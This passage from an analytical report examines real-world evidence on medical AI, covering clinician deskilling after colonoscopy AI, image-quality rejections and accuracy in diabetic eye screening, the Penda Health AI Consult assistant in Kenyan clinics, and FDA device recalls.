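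Almost equal numbers of patients had high-grade adenomas, 72 with AI and 79 without. A gap in cancers as large as the one between 16 and 31 would occur by chance about one time in 25. The cancers averaged 2 cm across, which makes them hard to overlook with or without AI, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching did not account for.

An American analysis of health records was more encouraging. Between six months and three years after a colonoscopy, 0.11% of patients in the "AI era" developed bowel cancer, compared with 0.21% of earlier patients, according to HMP Global Learning Network. However, the analysis compared two periods, so the difference would also include the effect of any other improvements between them. Its records also look incomplete, because they show advanced adenomas in fewer than 0.2% of patients, while Okumura's team found advanced growths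 in more than 4%.

No randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. The ACCEPT trial, which also supplied the data for the best-known study of deskilling, may help to settle the question.

### The Polish study

Four Polish centres in ACCEPT introduced AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, the system switched on and off automatically on different days, so the date of a colonoscopy determined whether it was done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues used the days without AI to measure how well the doctors worked alone.

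The researchers compared diagnostic colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction. The same 19 doctors performed both sets. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

| Period | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma | ADR |
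|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, called the result a surprise and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible, Fortune reported (Rogelberg, 2025).

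These figures count as evidence of deskilling only if four things are true. The fall must be larger than chance would produce. The doctors must have missed more adenomas, rather than seen patients who had fewer. AI must be the reason they missed more. And the doctors must have lost some ability, because inattention on the days without AI would produce the same figures.

The overall fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but a few doctors account for much of it. The adenoma detection rate of the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. If all the doctors had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, 26 of them examined by the five women. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect female doctors more, so the cause may be something particular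 to those few doctors or their centres.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the ADR, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. But over a third of the records lacked a reason for the examination, so the adjustment may have missed other differences.

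Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before AI was introduced and 0.063 in the later unaided examinations. They should have found fewer if the later patients had been healthier, so this is some evidence against a change in patients. It also suggests that any adenomas the doctors missed were mostly less dangerous, but the numbers are too small to be conclusive on either point.

A heavier workload is another possible explanation. The centres' diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length, and Rosenbluth points out in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that doctors may have paid less attention to each one. The increase in workload was probably smaller than these figures suggest, because neither includes the screening examinations that had stopped. The time doctors spent withdrawing the camera would show whether they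 were rushing, but the researchers had no data on it.

*Augmentation or erosion* lists a seasonal effect and a general trend as possible explanations for the drop in unaided detection. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, which would have exposed either one. It therefore gives reason to suspect that AI lowered unaided detection, but falls well short of proof.

Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that over-reliance makes doctors less motivated and less focused when the software is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. A doctor who is in the habit of waiting for the software to draw a box could probably return to searching properly much faster than one who has lost the skill. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades, so a change of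 habit seems more likely.

### Replies and later studies

The study drew several letters. One, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), has the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. It argues that doctors may be shifting their effort from spotting polyps to exposing the whole lining and judging which growths matter. This shift is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. In a reply printed alongside the letters, the Polish researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

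They also repeated a warning that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. If doctors in a trial use AI for some patients and work less carefully on the rest, the control group's results will be worse than normal. In the Polish data, AI appears to add 2.9 points to the ADR compared with unaided examinations from the same months, but the rate with AI was still 3.1 points lower than before AI was introduced. The veterans' study is much less vulnerable to this problem because its control hospitals did not receive the devices. Its gain of nearly five points suggests that deskilling can't explain the whole benefit, though it could explain part of the larger gains elsewhere.

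The main contrary result comes from Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. They measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
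|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after AI than before it. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three declined. The confidence interval for this group makes a lasting decline as large as the Polish one unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a fall of about five points. The measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. Since AI didn't raise the experienced doctors' detection rate, they may never have relied on it much.

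Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But the Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. Its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, because the centre had installed it in only half its rooms. Over three years, their unaided detection did not decline, and those who started with an ADR of at least 25% improved. General improvement over that time could have hidden some loss of skill, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

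### A weaker fallback

A hospital that tracks only its results with AI may not notice that its doctors have become worse at finding adenomas on their own. Suppose the software marks 90% of the adenomas that come into view and the doctor independently notices 75%. Together they catch 97.5%. If the doctor's rate then falls to 60%, they still catch 96%, and the hospital will probably see no change. But when the software isn't working, the doctor will miss 40% of the adenomas in view instead of 25%.

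The lost skill also matters when the software is on but performing badly. The experience with mammograms in Scotland suggests that an equipment upgrade could make software perform worse. If a new camera lowered the share the software catches to 60%, the doctor and the software would together catch 90% if the doctor had kept their original skill, but only 84% if they had lost some of it. A system's safety over time therefore depends partly on how well people can work when it fails.

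Some loss of skill may be acceptable. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth that new technologies have often made old skills obsolete without doing harm. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist, answered that AI is different because its performance can drift, so it needs long-term human oversight. Ahmad's argument is stronger in the case of colonoscopy, because a doctor who can no longer find polyps unaided would have difficulty noticing that the software is missing them.

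### Keeping the skill

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular sessions with the software off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Other proposals include competence tests for trainees, whose weaknesses AI could hide until they work without it, and prompts that make doctors commit to their own judgement.

Auditing individual doctors would take a long time. Detecting a fall in ADR from 28% to 22% with 80% power takes about 810 unaided colonoscopies in each period. The average doctor in the Polish study performed 76 across both periods. A hospital could pool its doctors' results, but a sharp decline in one doctor's ADR might not show in the average. Testing doctors on recorded video with known polyps would be quicker, though it would not measure how well they handle the camera.

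The Polish researchers wrote in their reply that few studies had tested these effects with outcomes that matter to patients. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still performed 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without it, far more unaided practice than most proposed remedies would provide, but their unaided detection still fell. The Japanese doctors also practiced often without AI, and their detection did not decline. If the Polish decline was real, the most popular remedy, regular practice with the software off, may not be enough, and doctors may also need feedback on what they missed. A trial could test this by randomly assigning doctors to AI alone, AI with regular unaided sessions, or AI with unaided sessions and feedback, then testing all of them without the software.

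## Diabetic eye screening and image quality

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It affects about 30% of people with diabetes and is a leading cause of preventable blindness in working-age adults, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Treatment works best before patients notice symptoms, so health services regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. A nurse or technician can take the photographs, and in some clinics software alone then determines who needs to see a specialist. There, no doctor examines the eye while the software is in use, whereas an endoscopist does examine the bowel. A poor photograph can therefore leave a patient without a diagnosis.

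### From photograph to referral

Developers train the software, a neural network, on photographs that doctors have graded. The usual grades are none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative, the stage at which fragile new blood vessels grow. Clinics typically refer patients with moderate or worse disease, which is called referable disease. They also refer patients with signs of swelling in the macula, the central part of the retina.

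The software checks whether a photograph is readable before grading it. A small pupil, a cataract or bad lighting can make it too dark or blurred. In 2018, American regulators cleared IDx-DR as the first AI system to detect diabetic retinopathy without a doctor's review. It needs two photographs of each eye and returns either one grade for the patient or a message that the quality is insufficient. RetCAD, a European product, gives every photograph a disease score from 0 to 5 and a quality score from 0 to 100. It recommends referral if the quality score is below 25.

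The developer has to choose how strict the quality check should be. A stricter check makes the software more accurate on the photographs it accepts, because it rejects the hardest ones, but it leaves more patients without a result. Clinics usually refer these patients to a specialist, which is safe only if the patients go.

### Google's system in Thailand

In 2016, Google researchers reported that a network trained on more than 128,000 photographs detected referable disease with a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity above 93%, according to the review *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) found that the system also did well on records from Thailand's national screening programme, but the test used only photographs good enough to grade.

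For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 Thai clinics. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses thought these visits unnecessary because they saw no disease in the photographs, and lost time trying to retake or edit the rejected images.

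Slow internet connections caused further delays. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. Under the old system, patients could wait ten weeks for a specialist elsewhere to read their photographs. The software gave most patients an answer much sooner, but the others now had to travel.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022), a larger Thai study, followed 7,651 patients from December 2018 to March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, and specialists checked every image as a safeguard. According to Retinal Physician, the share of images rejected in this study ranged from 8% to 39%. This wide range probably reflects differences in patients, lighting, equipment and staff.

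### Sensitivity for everyone screened

Published sensitivity figures usually cover only readable photographs. The sensitivity for everyone screened also depends on what happens to the rest:

overall sensitivity = (1 − r) × s + r × a.

Here, s is the sensitivity on readable photographs, r is the share of patients with the disease who get no result, and a is the share of those patients who then see a specialist.

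*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of IDx-DR on 1,716 patients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. An ophthalmologist also examined each patient through dilated pupils. On readable photographs, the software's sensitivity for referable disease was 90%. The published figures imply that 313 patients had referable disease and that 130 of them (42%) got no result, because staff could not take all four photographs or the software rejected them. The software detected 165 of the other 183.

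| Patients without a result who see a specialist | Cases found, out of 313 | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 295 | 94% |
| Half | 230 | 73% |
| 22% | 194 | 62% |
| None | 165 | 53% |

In a randomised trial of young people with diabetes, described in Retinal Physician, only 22% of those referred to an eye care provider completed the examination, while everyone offered AI screening on the spot did. These referrals were routine, and patients may take a referral more seriously when it follows a failed photograph.

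Patients without a result were also more likely to have referable disease. In Karlsburg, 42% of patients with referable disease got no result, compared with 31% of the others. Leaving out patients without a result therefore excludes a disproportionate share of the people screening is meant to find.

If every patient without a result sees a specialist, the programme is safe but saves less work. IDx-DR would have sent 900 of the 1,716 patients to an ophthalmologist, 571 of them only because it had no usable photographs. It would have missed two patients with severe disease.

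### Seven products on the same photographs

The choice of product matters too. In 2021, Lee and colleagues published a test of seven algorithms on 311,604 retinal photographs from 23,724 American veterans. According to Retinal Physician, the algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders. One detected only 74% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous stage. The researchers kept the products anonymous, so outsiders can't trace a poor result to a particular design. Other studies suggest why the products differed.

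One likely reason is the threshold for referral. With the manufacturer's threshold, RetCAD had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94% on the Karlsburg photographs. Poschkamp and colleagues lowered the threshold from a score of 2 to 0.1, which raised sensitivity to 94% but cut specificity to 69%. The same software could therefore have fallen in the middle of the veterans' range or above it, depending on the threshold. The new threshold would probably perform slightly worse on other patients, because the researchers chose it using the same patients they tested it on.

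Differences in training photographs are another likely reason. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a product developed on photographs that experts took in hospitals through dilated pupils. Field workers in India photographed 11,199 people with a handheld camera, without dilating their pupils. The software correctly classified only 63% of the eyes with referable disease. It also graded about 35% of the photographs that it should have rejected. Grading such a photograph can be more dangerous than rejecting it, because a patient with a false "no disease" result has no reason to see a specialist.

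A newer English comparison had better results. Rudnicka, Shakespeare, Owen and colleagues (2025) ran eight products on 1.2 million photographs from London's screening service, which dilates patients' pupils. Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 84% to 99%, and every product caught at least 95% of proliferative cases. But the products also flagged between 4% and 61% of healthy patients. Only eight of the 25 companies the researchers invited accepted, according to AOP's *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025). Companies with weaker products had more reason to decline, so the average product on the market may be worse than these eight.

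### Google's system in India

The best evidence on accuracy after release comes from Aravind Eye Hospitals, which had used Google's system to screen more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) analyzes photographs sampled at random about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023. The final sample had 4,537 photographs, one per patient, from 45 sites. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph.

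On readable photographs, the system's sensitivity for severe or proliferative disease was 97.0% (interval 92.6% to 99.2%), and its specificity was 96.4%. It graded four patients with severe or proliferative disease as having moderate disease, which still led to referral, so it referred all 146 patients in this group. By the rule of three, the true share it fails to refer could be as high as 2%. It failed to refer 3.7% of patients with sight-threatening disease, a broader category that includes swelling of the macula.

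These results are similar to those of earlier tests, so accuracy seems to have held up in ordinary use. But the researchers, many of whom worked for Google, published only one pooled result for the whole period, which can't show a trend. Yearly figures would not have shown one reliably either, because the sample contained only about eight severe or proliferative cases per quarter. Even comparing the first half of the period with the second would more likely than not have missed a fall in sensitivity from 97% to 90%.

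In one of the earlier tests, Limwattanayingyong and colleagues (2020) ran Google's system on the records of Thai patients from two screenings over two years. Brant and colleagues list its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease as 95.0% in the first round and 90.1% in the second, with almost the same specificity in both rounds. The software may not have deteriorated, because the first round would have removed many patients with obvious disease and left newer, subtler cases for the second.

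The system still rejected 20.9% of the Indian sample as unreadable, about the same share as in the Thai clinics, even though staff in India could take up to three photographs of each eye and dilate the pupils if all three failed. The rejection rate was 33% for patients over 60 and 15% for younger ones. The ophthalmologists classed only 13.1% of the sample as unreadable, so they could read at least 351 of the 947 photographs the system had rejected. Sending rejected photographs to a human grader first would therefore spare some patients a journey.

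### Better photographs

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, also produced results far less often in Karlsburg than in its original trial. That trial covered 900 patients in American primary care and found a sensitivity of 87.2%, with gradable images for 96.1% of patients, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. However, Brant and colleagues believed their Indian study was the first large report on the accuracy of any approved eye AI after its release, so doctors had little public evidence of how well IDx-DR performed in those clinics.

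*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) describes the first 875 patients in Karlsburg, up to November 2021. Staff could not photograph 10.5% of them, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%. The hospital did not dilate patients' pupils with drops or let staff retake rejected photographs, so a clinic that did both should get results for more patients.

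Poschkamp's study ran until the end of 2023 and appears to include the same patients, so subtracting the earlier figures gives the results for the later period. The share of patients without a result fell from 37% to about 30%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of the fall came from a drop in the share of patients whom staff could not photograph properly, from about 10% to 5%. The software's rejection rate hardly changed, from 26% to 25%. This suggests that the improvement came from the clinic rather than the model.

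The choice of camera may explain part of the difference. Staff got no images from 40% of the 47 early patients they photographed with a Zeiss camera. In the longer study, the hospital took nearly all its photographs with a Topcon. But staff may have used the Zeiss for patients who were harder to photograph.

Practice also reduces rejections. The software rejected 47% of a medical student's images on the first day and none by the fourth. After a 196-day break during the pandemic, it rejected 19%. The student photographed only 86 patients, so the daily figures are imprecise. The two nurses had similar rejection rates, but one was unable to photograph 16% of her patients, compared with 3% for the other.

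Dilating the pupils probably helps most. Only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm got a result from IDx-DR. Poschkamp and colleagues report that in the veterans' study, human graders found 2.5% of images unreadable where staff routinely dilated the pupils and 16.2% where staff dilated them only if they could not get an image otherwise. Dilating drops can, in rare cases, trigger acute glaucoma, a sudden rise in eye pressure. Hunfeld and colleagues cite a study in which this happened to two of 6,760 people.

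### Errors in the labels

A photograph can be sharp and still not show the disease. In Karlsburg, IDx-DR gave 26 patients a milder grade than the ophthalmologist who had examined their eyes. In 23 of these cases, an ophthalmologist who saw only the photographs also gave a milder grade. The damage may have been outside the frame. If so, detecting it would require a wider photograph rather than a better model.

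Errors in human grading are a separate problem because they can make the software's correct answers look wrong. When ophthalmologists in Karlsburg graded photographs they considered readable, they caught only 78% of the patients with referable disease. A study that treated their grades as correct would probably count some of the software's correct detections as false alarms.

When a disease is rare, a few wrong labels can distort a system's measured sensitivity. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients have severe disease and a perfect system flags exactly those 40. If the graders recognise all 40 but also mark 1% of the healthy patients as severe, the records will show about 50 severe cases. The system will seem to have missed about ten of them, so its measured sensitivity will be about 80%.

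Having several experts grade each photograph and discuss their disagreements reduces such errors. Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020) found in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* that these discussions can also help train graders. Brant and colleagues instead kept only the photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus. This made the labels more reliable but probably removed some of the hardest cases, so the system's accuracy across all patients may be lower than 97%.

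The software can also seem to improve when a lenient grader replaces a strict one, just as a change in how a hospital records sepsis can distort the results of a sepsis model. Having the new grader regrade a sample of the old photographs would show whether the software had improved or only the grading standard had changed.

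## A language-model assistant in Kenyan clinics

Software for diabetic eye screening does one narrow task, but a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to generate text, can comment on almost any illness. Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used one since February 2024 to check its clinicians' work. Its assistant, AI Consult, runs on a model from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT.

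Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship instead of a medical degree. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy whose fever and stuffy nose looked like a cold to clinical officer Vyonne Njeri. AI Consult flagged his fast heart rate. Njeri listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

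### How AI Consult works

In the first version of the assistant, clinicians clicked a button to request advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that clinicians used the assistant in 4% of visits at first and 47% eight months later. They often skipped it when a case looked familiar, so it could not catch mistakes they made when they were confident.

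The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), it starts whenever a clinician finishes a key part of the record, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medication. The software sends the model everything entered so far, without the patient's name, along with local treatment guidelines and examples of good responses. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

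Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then leave the plan as it is or change it, in which case the model checks it again.

### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues studied this version in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Nearly all of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. For the others, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording its warnings without showing them. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579.

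OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had used AI Consult, scored the patient history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. The published figures imply that the physicians still found a treatment error in about 49% of visits with AI Consult, compared with about 57% of visits without it.

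Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would make a real improvement harder to detect but would not create a false one.

A bigger weakness is that the physicians relied on written records to rate the visits. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. Some of their visits may have scored better because the clinicians explained the same decision more fully.

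The study found no clear benefit to patients. In follow-up calls after eight days, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain the difference, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

Staff also filed 12 safety reports, and reviewers found none in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. Two patients in these reports died, and the model had issued red warnings about both. One patient's clinician was in the group that couldn't see the warnings. The other patient, an infant with low oxygen, came early in the rollout, when red warnings did not reliably appear on the screen. The model had recommended oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw the advice.

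### The model or the training

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last response on at least one part of the record was red. At the start, this share was 35% to 40% both for clinicians with AI Consult and for those without it, so the warnings were making little difference. It then fell to 20% for clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% for the others.

During the introduction period in February, Penda rewrote the model's instructions to prevent unnecessary warnings and fixed a fault that delayed responses. From March, respected colleagues coached clinicians in using the tool, and managers showed each clinician how their share of visits left in red compared with their peers'. The table shows how much lower the error rate was with AI Consult in each period.

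| Type of error | Reduction during introduction (interval) | Reduction with active support (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 16.7% (4.5% to 27.3%) | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7% to 23.6%) | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

Korom and colleagues credit active support with much of the improvement. But if the true effect had been the same in both periods, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one for treatment about one time in 14, and the one for diagnosis nearly one time in five. The fall in visits left in red is stronger evidence that clinicians changed how they worked.

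Penda used GPT-4o as its default model in both periods, so a switch to a better model does not explain the fall. The new instructions probably don't either, because they also applied in shadow mode, where the share left in red did not fall. That leaves coaching and faster responses, whose effects the study cannot separate. Faster responses could matter because a warning is of little use after the clinician has explained the treatment to the patient. Penda could measure the effect of coaching by giving every clinician the same software and randomly choosing which clinics receive coaching.

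Clinicians also seem to have learned to avoid the warnings. In the AI group, the share of visits in which the model's first response to at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians may have become better at medicine, or better at writing notes that don't trigger warnings. The two can overlap. For example, missing vital signs trigger a red warning, so a clinician who measures them earlier avoids the warning and has better information for a diagnosis.

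The model's colours partly matched the physicians' judgement. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the model's last response on diagnosis was red, and in 21% where it was green. For tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. For treatment, they found errors in a third of visits even when the last response was green. Automation bias would therefore be dangerous here, because a green response did not reliably mean that the plan was right.

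### The randomised trial

A stronger test of patient outcomes, with far fewer patients lost to follow-up, began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded it, and the health charity PATH sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

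The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher.

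The adjustment probably reversed the result because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, treated 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of the others. WEMU reported the adjusted figure, a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although before adjustment treatment failed for slightly more patients in the AI group.

The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. He was probably referring to hospital admissions and deaths, for which the paper estimates that a trial would need more than 100,000 people. Confirming a 23% fall in treatment failures would take about 39,000, based on the approximation used for Waymo's crash rates and the trial's own allowance for patients who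 share a clinician.

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the records. As in the first study, clinicians with AI Consult did better, with 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of an appropriate treatment plan. But the trial found no improvement in several decisions, including whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics and whether clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these patient groups were small, but the results add to the suspicion that AI Consult improved the notes more than the care. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

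The trial may also have underestimated the tool's benefit. It took place in the same company's clinics, so many clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult for weeks beforehand. If they had learned anything from it, their patients would have benefited too. The trial also added no incentives for clinicians to follow the advice. In a sample of 1,000 red warnings, clinicians fully followed 20%, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%.

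### Errors that reach the notes

The best measurement of how often the model's mistakes enter patients' records comes from the first version. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. In 50 of them (3.4%), the model's response contained a hallucination (invented or inaccurate information). In one, the model expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

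The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), most often about medication. In 67 of these (4.6% of all visits reviewed), the advice appeared at least partly in the final notes. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result. The tool also helped clinicians reduce a risk in their original notes in 118 visits.

Clinicians wrote these notes themselves, so the 4.6% measures how often bad advice got past a human check. The error rate could be quite different where a model drafts the whole note and a clinician only approves it. Clinicians rejected the harmful advice in 42% of cases, which suggests that their approval would be an unreliable safeguard, although some of the advice may have matched what they already planned to do.

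In Penda's own audit of the first version, its quality team rated 99 responses and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none among 99 would be about one in 3,000. The two teams must have judged harm differently or reviewed different kinds of response. The physicians reviewed only the longest type of response, which has more room for mistakes.

This makes it hard to tell whether the tool became safer. In the later trial, the expert panel judged 4.2% of the red warnings it reviewed to be unsafe or inappropriate, a little over half the earlier rate of harmful advice. But the panel, the instructions and the type of response were all different. As with retinal photographs, the same physicians would need to rate both versions to show a trend.

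### When the supplier changes the model

A conventional sepsis model gives the same score for the same inputs until someone installs a new version. AI Consult's model runs on OpenAI's computers, and Penda pays for access but cannot inspect it. Korom and colleagues see an advantage in Penda being able to switch to any other model without redesigning the tool. But a new model may need different instructions to issue red warnings at the right times, much as the mammography software in Scotland needed new thresholds after the machines were upgraded.

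It is sometimes unclear which model a study tested. Obong'o and colleagues report that the assistant used GPT-4 from February to October 2024, but the safety review reports GPT-4o for July to September of that year. The randomised trial report specifies a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the trial enrolled its first patients in April 2025. The release date may be an error for May 2024, when OpenAI first released GPT-4o, or the model may have changed during the trial.

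The tool's name also causes confusion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* describes AI Consult 2.0, used in the trial, as a separate system from the tool in the first study, whereas the trial paper describes the two as almost identical.

Answers can also vary between runs of the same model. A language model builds its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from a set of weighted options. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely piece. Penda set it to 0.1 in the trial, which makes answers fairly consistent but leaves some variation. Suppose a record with a dangerous omission triggers a red warning in 90% of runs. A single test run will probably show the warning, but clinics that see 50 such cases can expect no warning in about five. Testers therefore need to run each record several times.

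Penda can safely test a replacement model in shadow mode, running it on real visits without showing clinicians its warnings. Physicians would still have to review about 1,900 warnings from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe warnings from 4% to 6%. Shadow mode also can't show how clinicians would respond to the warnings. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast, and a more accurate but slower model might help patients less if its warnings came too late.

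Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better and describe their trial as a benchmark for one point in time. OpenAI says that scores on HealthBench, its test of medical answers, doubled between GPT-4o and a later model, o3. That makes better advice likely, but the trial's safety findings apply only to the version it tested. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so it is largely up to Penda whether to repeat the trial's safety checks after a change of model.

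## Recalls and injury reports of medical AI devices

Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, but in the United States, most software that reads medical images or guides surgery needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps public databases of recalls and of reported malfunctions, injuries and deaths. These databases cover far more AI products than researchers have followed in use, so they are an obvious place to look for signs that medical AI gets safer or more dangerous the longer it is in use.

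### How devices reach the market

Most AI devices enter the American market through 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Of the 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 668 took this route. Another 20 used the De Novo route for new kinds of device, which requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness. Only three went through premarket approval, the strictest procedure.

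A 510(k) application doesn't have to include a trial on patients. Comparison with an older product is less reassuring for a neural network than for a surgical clamp, whose behaviour engineers can largely predict from its shape and material. Two programs with the same purpose can perform very differently, as the seven retinal products did on the veterans' photographs. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation, says in Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* that the older product may not even use AI. Each newly cleared device can also serve as the comparison for the next one, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in the evidence can spread along such chains.

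### What the recall studies found

A manufacturer that discovers a defect usually starts the recall itself and notifies the FDA, which adds the recall to a public database. The manufacturer may remove the product from hospitals, or only correct the software or send users a warning. A recall is therefore evidence that someone found a fault and acted on it, but not of how often the fault occurred.

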